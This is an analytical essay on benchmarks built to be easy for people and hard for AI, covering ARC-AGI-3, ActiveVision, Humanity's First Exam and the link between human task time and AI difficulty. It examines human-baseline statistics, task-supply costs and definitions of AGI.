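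Greg Kamradt replied that one bad game might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It is still reasonable to think that practice helped, but one small private benchmark can't show how much, and the result isn't direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

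Leaked games are a less likely explanation. The foundation gives the 55 fully private games to very few partners, and contest entries have to play them offline. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the December results, though no one won the $700,000 grand prize. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won a milestone prize in June, was a small open model that played by writing and running Python code.

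At the end of 2026, models from outside the leading companies still did poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even when they did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but it scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with Sonnet 5.5's 72.4%. The harness may account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but an October model from DeepSeek also scored 78.1% on the puzzles and only 5.8% on the games.

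## Everyday questions, sight and consistency, 2023 to 2026

ARC Prize invented puzzles and games with rules that nobody could have seen before. Other researchers used more familiar material to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. They tried everyday questions, realistic pictures, and simple requests repeated until a model made a mistake.

### Everyday questions written by hand

GAIA, which researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere published in 2023, has 466 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps. A typical one involves finding a fact on a website and doing some arithmetic with it. Two people other than its writer answered each question independently, and it went in unchanged only if both matched the writer's answer. People scored 92%, and GPT-4 with add-on tools scored 15%. Though easy to understand, the hardest questions took people more than 15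 minutes each. By February 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Deep Research averaged 67%.

SimpleBench (2024), from the YouTube channel AI Explained, has about 200 multiple-choice questions about ordinary situations. In one of them, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the solver has to say how many whole cubes are left. The answer is none, because the ice melts, but the question is worded like an algebra problem. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at release, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. A model that matched the human average would still miss about one question in six.

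The later scores on both tests come from models that their makers have since replaced several times.

### Pictures that need more than one look

*An Exam for Active Observers* introduced a visual test called ActiveVision in July 2026. The test has 85 items, five for each of 17 types of task. The task types fall into three groups, and people did well on all of them.

| Kind of task | Example | Items | Three people | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
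|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Count the closed loops in a tangle of ropes | 25 | 95% | 12% | 8% |
| Tracing | List the labels along a rope, in order | 25 | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Comparing | Count the fabric patches that match a template | 35 | 94% | 14% | 3% |

One of the tracing tasks shows a rope with many crossings and several labelled points. The solver starts at a green "S" and lists the labels in order until the rope ends. A person follows the rope to the first crossing, sees which strand continues in the same direction, notes any label along the way, and goes on to the next crossing. Each step depends on what the person saw in the previous one. The three participants got all five of these items right, and the six models got none right.

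The tasks in ActiveVision are meant to be impossible to solve from a description of the picture. A model normally converts an image once into a fixed series of tokens, and a short summary such as "six red circles at the top left" is enough to answer many visual questions. ActiveVision puts objects in arbitrary positions, with arbitrary outlines and curves. Even 20 scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, too many to describe in a sentence. A solver therefore has to return to the picture while working, which the paper calls active observation.

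A program first draws the exact shapes, so the designers know the right answer. OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-2 then turns the drawing into a realistic scene. For example, a chain of arrows might become stepping stones linked by footprints. A response counts as correct only if it matches the answer exactly.

The paper doesn't describe a minimum human solve rate or a filter based on model failures. The designers sampled five items from each program's output, so the low scores don't come from keeping only the items a model happened to miss. However, they were looking for a weakness when they chose the 17 task types.

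### How the models failed

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased its cost per item nearly a hundredfold but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Its score without reasoning was the same as its score when the researchers removed the picture.

The errors differed by task group. When counting, models reported too few objects, and they missed a larger share as the scene became more crowded. When comparing two panels for differences, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest settings. On the three tasks that require listing things in order along a path, none of the 270 answers from 18 runs with various models and settings was completely right. Most went wrong by the first or second step.

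That last result makes the paper's diagnosis less certain. If models failed mainly because they could not keep returning to a picture, one might expect them to start well and lose their place later. Failing at the first or second step suggests that they also see too little detail in a single look. The test shows convincingly that these models could not scan, trace or compare, but it doesn't cleanly separate a failure to look again from a failure to see enough detail.

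The scores are also weak evidence of which model sees best, because GPT-5.5 solved only six more of the 85 items than Claude Fable 5 (nine versus three).

### What three participants can establish

The three people answered 245 of 255 questions correctly (96.1%). Their weakest task was counting the shapes that appear exactly once among many duplicates, where they got 12 of 15 right. Each worked alone on a web page at their own pace and took 31 to 69 minutes to finish all 85 items, an average of about 34 seconds per item.

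People who had seen only the finished pictures rarely disagreed with the answer key, which is good evidence that the key is sound. If GPT-image-2 had joined two ropes or lost a region while turning a drawing into a picture, the official answer would have been wrong and people would have disagreed with it. Their agreement also shows that the tasks are possible, because someone guessing would be very unlikely to list half a dozen labels in the right order.

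Three people are too few to show how well the public would do, though. If only 37% of adults could score 94% or more, three adults chosen at random would still all reach that score about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% threshold, then, the result rules out only shares below about 37%, and even that assumes the participants were chosen at random.

The comparison with the models doesn't need that much precision. Even if the typical adult scored only 60%, that would be more than five times GPT-5.5's score. With a gap this wide, a small human sample is enough until models get much better, when it will matter whether the human average is 80% or 96%.

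### Models that write their own vision code

ActiveVision's main scores come from models working without tools. The researchers also tested three coding agents, which could crop and measure the picture and write programs to analyse it. The coding-agent setup improved scores a great deal.

| Model | Without tools | As a coding agent | Agent's cost per item | Agent's time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
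| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | $7.63 | 13.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | $2.74 | 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | $4.23 | 14.7 minutes |

The agents did best on comparisons, because a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. Tracing remained hard. GPT-5.5 solved one item out of 25, Opus 4.8 solved three and Fable 5 solved ten. No agent ever correctly counted the loops in a tangle.

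In one task that the GPT-5.5 agent failed, a picture showed a net of beads and strands lying on cobblestones, and the agent had to count the areas that the strands enclosed. In a connected net whose strands don't cross, the number of enclosed areas equals the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. As a shortcut, the agent wrote code to count the strands and beads, but because of the texture of the stones, it found only 67 of the 77 strands and 56 of the 68 beads. It therefore answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12, but the right answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10.

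In a hedge maze task, a Claude agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent then looked at its marked-up picture and said that the route never crossed a hedge. The paper concludes that an agent with weak sight can't tell when its code has gone wrong, so tools move the problem to the checking stage. These examples fit that conclusion, but Fable 5's jump from 3.5% to 50.6% also shows that an agent can often succeed without good sight.

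All these results are for models from mid-2026 or earlier. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have since had successors, and models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 over a similar period, so these scores are a poor guide to how the models of December 2026 would perform.

Progress has been quicker on BabyVision, a January 2026 visual test built from tasks that young children can do. In the original results, adults averaged 94.1% and the best model scored 49.7%. By June, the leaderboard website LLM Stats listed a score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

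### Sixteen right answers in a row

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that makes easy questions harder by requiring consistent answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do, but people who rely on a model also need to know how often it fails at simple things. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam.

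The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question, called a seed, and three variations on it. One published prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The solver has to separate the words and count to the third letter in each. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Another prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four.

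A seed had to meet several conditions:

- it tests a single skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule;
- at least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries;
- reviewers agree that it is simple to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

DeepMind calls the reviewers' part "virality criteria". It began by collecting AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions to avoid leaks. The writers produced 321 seeds that met these conditions, and the exam includes 136 of them.

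DeepMind also tested the seeds on people, and at least three of four independent raters answered each one correctly, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. This is a much stricter rule than ARC-AGI-3's, which requires two solvers out of ten. A question that only one person in five can answer has about a 3% chance of passing DeepMind's rule and about a 62% chance of passing ARC-AGI-3's. Because the panel is so small, a question that half of people can answer still has a 31% chance of passing DeepMind's.

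The condition on the AI side is much weaker. Five models answer each question four times, and DeepMind's rule keeps the question if at least one of the 20 answers is wrong. If every model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, the chance of at least one mistake is still 46%. Unlike adversarial filtering, the rule therefore keeps many questions that models nearly always get right, some because of a single chance mistake.

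Unsurprisingly, the best models do very well on a single try. Faisal gives 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The exam's main score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 right answers. On this measure, Astra scored 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models 18.6%. The top five averaged 85.8%, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

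### How much a perfect record demands

If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten answers in a row right.

| Chance of one right answer | Four in a row | Ten in a row | Sixteen in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| 97.8% | 91% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 44% |
| 90.8% | 68% | 38% | 21% |

By this calculation, Astra's 97.8% on single tries should have produced a score of about 70% on whole families. It scored 92.4%, so its mistakes cannot be independent. They must be concentrated in a few families, because several mistakes in the same family lower the score no more than one does.

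Suppose a model never makes a mistake on 126 families and gives a wrong answer 30% of the time on the other ten. It would answer 97.8% of single prompts correctly and get a perfect record on about 93% of families, close to both of Astra's figures. Astra probably doesn't divide this neatly, but the example suggests that its mistakes are concentrated in a few families, where it is still usually right, rather than scattered randomly across all of them.

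Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap between 100% with retries and 92.4% without them as a sign that the model has the ability but doesn't use it consistently. That is reasonable for a prompt that a model gets right nine times in ten. It is less convincing for a prompt with only a few plausible answers, such as a small count, because a model that is partly guessing will often be right at least once in four tries.

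Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. Following paths and counting are also central to ActiveVision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include a picture, so a prompt with a picture was at least about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, as it had in ActiveVision.

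### Were people held to the same demand?

Faisal reports that, with one try at each question, the human raters averaged 90.8% and the top five models scored 96% to 98%. Those models had already overtaken the raters before DeepMind asked for any consistency.

If the human average comes from the same answers that DeepMind used to choose the seeds, it is probably a little high, as in the ARC-AGI studies. The three-of-four rule alone would then guarantee an average of at least 75%.

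Someone who answers 90.8% of questions correctly and makes independent mistakes would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, close to the weakest model's score. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher. But the share of families in which a person gets every answer right can't exceed their overall share of right answers. If the variations are as hard as the seeds, the average rater could not have scored above 90.8% on the exam's main measure, whereas Astra scored 92.4%.

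So Humanity's First Exam is not a test that is easy for people but hard for GPT-6.2 Astra. It may still be such a test for weaker models, but showing that would require human scores on whole families.

There are good reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people. Rojas points out that small error rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a job with 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds. Companies may also run the same model millions of times, and people already expect a calculator to be right every time. These reasons support measuring consistency, but they don't show that ordinary people can easily achieve a perfect record.

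DeepMind could not simply give people the full exam, because repeating a question four times to the same person would mostly test memory. It could give each person all four variations once and score models the same way. With 90.8% of individual answers correct, people would get all four right about 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and at most 90.8% of the time if their mistakes clustered.

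## Whether enough such tasks can still be found

A question could enter Humanity's First Exam even if five models had missed it only once in 20 answers. A designer who wants tasks that models usually fail has to be stricter, and will throw away more candidates:

tasks kept = candidates × share that people pass × share of those that AI fails.

The ARC Prize Foundation kept 135 of its 414 candidate games, about one in three. In March 2026 it could ignore the last factor because leading models failed almost every task. The table shows what happens as models improve, assuming one candidate in three still passes the human test.

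| Share of human-passed tasks that AI fails | Candidates per task kept | Candidates for a set of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 3 | 405 |
| 50% | 6 | 810 |
| 10% | 30 | 4,050 |
| 1% | 300 | 40,500 |

Testing costs rise just as steeply. A panel of ten people costs about $145 per game, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. If people try every candidate and Astra plays only the games that people pass, testing costs about $1,550 per kept game when Astra fails half of the games it plays, and about $78,000 when it fails 1%. Developers also have to build the candidates. The foundation once told donors that $5,000 would pay for one game. If that sum also covers the two rejected candidates for each successful one, 300 candidates would cost about $500,000 to build.

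The last factor is also likely to be smaller than a designer would guess from a model's overall failure rate. Wang, Insulla and Montanari found that within a family of puzzles, those that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too. Suppose people pass 100 of 300 candidate tasks and a model fails 30. If the two results were unrelated, about ten of the model's failures would be on tasks that people pass. If people also failed 27 of those 30 tasks, only three would be left.

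A designer can get more tasks by relaxing what counts as an AI failure. If models are right 97% of the time and one candidate in three passes the human test, the designer needs 100 candidates for each task kept. Humanity's First Exam counted a single miss in 20 answers as a failure, which would cut that number to about seven. Many of the tasks kept this way are not really hard for AI, since models usually answer them correctly.

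### Generators, crowds and AI-written tasks

Software can generate candidate tasks with little effort, but once a model has learned a family of tasks, as happened with older CAPTCHAs, almost none of the tasks in that family are still hard for it. New families are scarce, and people have had to invent them, as with the 27 kinds of puzzle in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and the 17 kinds of picture in ActiveVision.

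Generators also help the companies that train models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way for a developer to close the gap between people and a model on one type of task. The developer asks the model to write and solve more tasks of that type, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. This can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the format so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new task. The foundation believes this happened to the benchmark's first two versions, so it concludes that hidden tasks must now differ in kind from any that designers publish. Every hidden set then needs new ideas of its own, which makes the supply problem worse.

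Crowds might supply some of these tasks. *Let a thousand benchmarks bloom*, an essay written the week ARC-AGI-2 came out, proposes adding a metaphorical clue to ARC-style puzzles. In one example, a red dot moves along grey lines, and the solver has to say where it will go next. Without the clue, most people shown the puzzle made one of two wrong guesses. With the clue "One step closer to freedom", they understood almost at once that the lines form a path with an exit and that one "step" takes the dot as far as the next turn. The essay argues that people with no technical skills can write such puzzles if they have used chatbots enough to know where chatbots go wrong.

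That would greatly increase the number of possible authors, but the essay offers little evidence of how many usable tasks they would produce. Its writer had about two dozen puzzles and had not yet tested the prediction that models would struggle with them. The clue also requires English and a feel for metaphor, and ARC Prize's rules forbid tasks that require such knowledge. The foundation also had help with ideas from the public and the data company Surge AI, but still found ideas the hardest part of making games.

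Far more people work on solving these tasks than on making them. The foundation's studio hired eleven developers. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered the two ARC Prize contests in 2026 and submitted 98,208 entries.

An AI model can sometimes write tasks that it can't solve, because making a task can be much easier than solving it. A program that draws a tangled rope has the order of the labels before it starts drawing, while the solver has to recover that order from the picture. In ActiveVision, GPT-image-2 painted realistic versions of scenes that GPT-5.5 then failed to read. But people had chosen the types of task. A model that could reliably invent new types that are easy for people and hard for models would change the yield calculation more than any generator, and it would also be very useful for training the next model to solve them.

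### Are the tasks still easy?

Designers can also keep up the supply by accepting tasks that are less easy for people. The three versions of ARC Prize's benchmark have moved in that direction.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 30 seconds (average) | 300 seconds (average) | 8.1 minutes (median, solved games) |
| Human success | 64–76% of public puzzles, within three tries | 60% of semi-private puzzles, within two tries | 42% of plays of public games |
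| Candidates that passed the human test | No figure | At most 79% | 33% |

The times are less comparable than they look. The 30-second figure comes from the foundation, but LeGris and colleagues measured more than four minutes per attempt on the easier half of ARC-AGI-1, almost as long as the foundation gives for ARC-AGI-2. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave Scientific American much shorter times for both versions, about five seconds for a puzzle from the first and a minute or two for one from the second. The second version takes people at least ten times as long as the first by both the foundation's figures and Kamradt's.

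The step from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is smaller than it appears, because each game has at least six levels. At 8.1 minutes a game, a successful player averages at most 81 seconds a level. One could fairly describe a game as a chain of small tasks, each about as quick as an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle or quicker. But a player has to complete them all in a row, and most plays of the public games ended before the last level.

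The written rule still requires at least two people to solve a task before it is admitted, but the number of testers has changed. According to Chollet and colleagues, between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, while the foundation aimed for ten testers on every ARC-AGI-3 game. A task that half of people can solve has a 25% chance of passing with two testers, since both must succeed, and a 99% chance with ten. Unless the foundation stopped testing easy tasks early, the two-solver minimum was therefore less strict for ARC-AGI-3 than for some ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

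The usual description of the tasks is out of date. ARC Prize's overview of the series still calls them tasks "that humans solve effortlessly", and Kamradt told Scientific American that "the average human can do these tasks". According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk, Kamradt made the more careful claim that at least some people can solve each task, though no one person needs to solve them all. The foundation has kept to that weaker standard, but if "easy" means that most people succeed quickly, it has loosened that requirement.

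Some newer benchmarks don't show this drift. ActiveVision and the moving-dot CAPTCHAs, both from the second half of 2026, use tasks that human testers found quick and easy and that models failed, but both test vision. In abstract reasoning, where ARC Prize was looking, the tasks that were still hard for models in March had become fairly hard for people too.

### Human time as a guide to AI difficulty

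If tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, designers can easily get low AI scores by allowing tasks to take people longer. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress on this assumption. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

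Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the assumption from the other direction. They estimated how hard each task was for AI without using any human times, then checked whether the estimate matched the times. Their method comes from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ, and every task a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model solves a task is

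1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The researchers fitted the abilities and difficulties to a large table of successes and failures, then compared the difficulty, *b*, with human completion times on METR's 170 software tasks, which range from single computer operations to AI research problems. Difficulty for AI rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fitted line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

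By this measure, tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are large exceptions. The best models in the study had a time horizon of roughly two hours. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a successful player 8.1 minutes, about a fifteenth of that, so its difficulty is 3.3 units below the ability of a model with that horizon. With *a* set at 1, the formula gives such a model a 96% chance of finishing the game. In March 2026 the leading models scored 0.5% or less. The comparison is rough, because METR timed experts on software while the foundation timed the general public on games, and because the official harness was discarding some models' reasoning. But the gap between the prediction and the scores is far larger than those differences could plausibly explain.

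Such exceptions may well be more common than an R² of 0.81 suggests. A strong correlation is easy to get when tasks range from seconds to hours, because almost any measure of difficulty will separate a single click from a research project. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the R² was only 0.45, although 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the real ones. The researchers also dropped every Cybench task that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate a task's difficulty from failures alone. This would have removed any task that people solve quickly and every model fails, which is the kind of task an ARC-style designer is looking for.

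The pattern also varies by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models could handle only much shorter tasks when they had to operate a computer through its screen than when the work was mainly intellectual. They were improving about as fast on screen tasks but were some two years behind. If time horizons double every six months, a two-year lag makes them one-sixteenth as long, so a designer could find many short screen tasks that models failed even while they handled long coding tasks. METR also cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one such benchmark, so many of those tasks may have been hard for AI only because the models had poor tools. For questions about videos, the link between length and difficulty was too weak to calculate a time horizon.

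Some apparent exceptions may be errors in the human times. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which examines what human time doesn't explain about METR's tasks, suggests that better timing might reveal a pattern. It notes that tasks relying on live websites can change after people have been timed on them. Human times can also mislead because people give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports that reasoning models, like people, take longer on harder problems, but that a model spends more tokens on the same problem when it gets it wrong than when it gets it right. People in the ARC-AGI-3 study, by contrast, quit the games they failed sooner than they finished the others. A short average time can therefore mean that a task is easy or that many people gave up.

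### If nobody can find any more

Kamradt gave Scientific American two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One is a system that learns as efficiently as a person. Under the other, which Kamradt called "observational", AGI has not arrived as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find problems that people can solve and AI can't, and it has arrived once nobody can find any.

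This definition is attractive because developers can't train a model for it directly. They can prepare a model for any fixed test, but not for every task that a hostile and inventive person may think of next year. The definition also doesn't require anyone to settle what intelligence is. If thousands of people search freely for a task that is easy for people and hard for the system, with money and reputation to gain from a single success, and they all fail, it would be hard to name an ability that people have and the system lacks.

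Failing to find more such tasks doesn't show that none remain. Suppose a studio tests 300 games that people can finish and a model finishes them all. If the model fails 1% of such games, the studio had about a 5% chance of seeing this result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 successes can't reliably rule out a failure rate of 1%, and the result applies only to the kind of game the studio thinks of making. In practice, a search will stop when finding the next task becomes too expensive, well before anyone can show that there isn't one.

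The other half of the definition, that a single remaining gap rules out AGI, also seems too strict. A blind person would fail every item in ActiveVision, but that wouldn't mean they lacked general intelligence. If a model can't see words in moving dots, it has a gap in its vision, and whether that matters for AGI depends on what else it can't do.

After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system was AGI. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) gives the same caution about the second version. Case and Danger explain this caution by comparing the first ARC-AGI to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used to test early vision systems. A system had to be able to read the digits to have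 any useful vision, but doing so still left it far from seeing as people do.

#### The tasks that don't fit in a benchmark

ARC Prize is cautious partly because of the format of ARC-AGI-3, which it concedes has a "tightly bounded scope", with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly describe AI's recent victories over human experts as coming on tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. If benchmarks contain only tasks of this kind, AI could solve them all while many tasks that people find easy remained outside the benchmarks.

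Kamradt's examples of human learning were speaking English, driving a car and riding a bike. Most people learn these without special talent, but two of the three need a body or a vehicle, and all three take weeks or years. AI progress on such physical tasks appears slower in METR's data. In July 2025 the time horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for competition mathematics.

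ARC Prize's method for admitting tasks is also too expensive for long ones. The foundation paid its testers roughly $87 an hour, so three months of full-time work would cost about $45,000 per person, or $450,000 for a panel of ten. If people could do one candidate task in three, each task that passed would cost over $1.3 million before anyone tried it on a model. A designer would naturally choose eight-minute games instead and never find out whether AI fails at the long tasks.

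This objection doesn't refute the observational definition, because learning to drive is also a problem that people can solve. But it is a reason not to infer from an exhausted benchmark that no such problems are left. It also makes the definition much harder to apply, because nobody has an easy way to search through tasks that are physical or take months.

#### Gaps that training closes

A more sceptical view is that each gap closes because developers train models on it, which is little evidence of whether a model could close the next one alone. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a forum post, argued that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-like questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, while the developers of the models it was compared with had not. o3 had also not decided to practise by itself, so people had to arrange it. If general intelligence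 requires countless other skills that are as hard to acquire, and people have to notice and train each one, passing this test brings a model only one skill closer to general intelligence.

The best evidence for this view is that success on one test transfers poorly to similar ones. Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, although both tests require finding unfamiliar rules on a coloured grid. Leading models also scored near zero on each new version at first, however well they had done on the previous one.

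Other evidence counts against it. Before launch, the foundation expected even models that could finish the games to need many more actions than people, because they would learn less from each action. But once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, and GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Practice on lookalike games could produce some of this, but it could hardly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only how the model's memory worked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that July that low ARC-AGI-3 scores were "a fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memory or understood unfamiliar games better. Within two months the low scores had largely vanished, and both improvements seem to have contributed.

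If models improve on a benchmark format only because developers train on it, leading models should again score near zero on the day the next new format is released. If the models have become better at learning in general, their first-day scores should rise from one new format to the next, even when designers do their best to prevent it. Scores from months after release can't distinguish these explanations, because by then developers have had time to train on the format.

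#### Finding gaps for their own sake

*Let a thousand benchmarks bloom* gives a reason to keep looking for such tasks whether or not enough can be found. It treats each benchmark as a way to study one part of the gap between people and machines. That gap probably consists of many separate abilities, so many benchmarks are to be expected, and adding one doesn't change the criteria for AGI because it was never meant to be one of them. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

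The record supports this modest view better than it supports any of the claims about AGI. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 led OpenAI to discover that the official harness was deleting its model's reasoning, which helps anyone building a similar agent. The failures on ActiveVision are a reason not to trust mid-2026 models to trace a wire in a photograph. Both findings would still be useful if a later model passed the test, and their value doesn't depend on whether the failures show a lack of general intelligence.

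However, this is a weaker reason to require that tasks be easy for people. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misreads scans will care about the mistakes even if an untrained person would have made them too. Using tasks that are easy for people mainly makes a gap in a model's abilities easy to check and surprising enough for people to notice.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to come out in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to go further. Case and Danger also expected ARC-AGI-4 to test open-ended innovation, but noted that there was no official release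 material when they wrote.

Neither Faisal's report nor ARC Prize's September post says whether untrained people must find the new tasks easy. The overview of the series still puts "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" at the core of its design, and adds that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". It would be hard to build one test around both statements, because few members of the public could be relied on to have an original idea in a 90-minute session.

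The second statement has also become harder to defend. Faisal writes that the ARC Prize team pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign of what AI could do in 2026. The team says AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally. On that view, people still have to decide which problem to pose, or think of a concept that nobody has yet formalised.

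Benchmark designers could try to keep tasks easy for people and hard for AI by asking for small inventions. Most people can make up a new rule for a children's game or find a use for a broken umbrella, and a panel of ten could confirm this. Such tasks would be harder to score than ARC-AGI tasks, which so far have all had a right answer or a winning state that a program can recognise. A new idea has to be judged for novelty and usefulness. If judges can do that consistently enough to rank models, developers can use the same judgements as a reward in training.

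The other way is to test inventions that matter and accept that most people would fail. ARC-AGI-4 would then resemble the expert benchmarks that Kamradt has criticised, and a low AI score would no longer show that a model lacks an ability that ordinary people have. Readers will be able to tell which way the foundation has gone from the admission rule, which specifies how many untrained people must solve a task, out of how many, and in how long.
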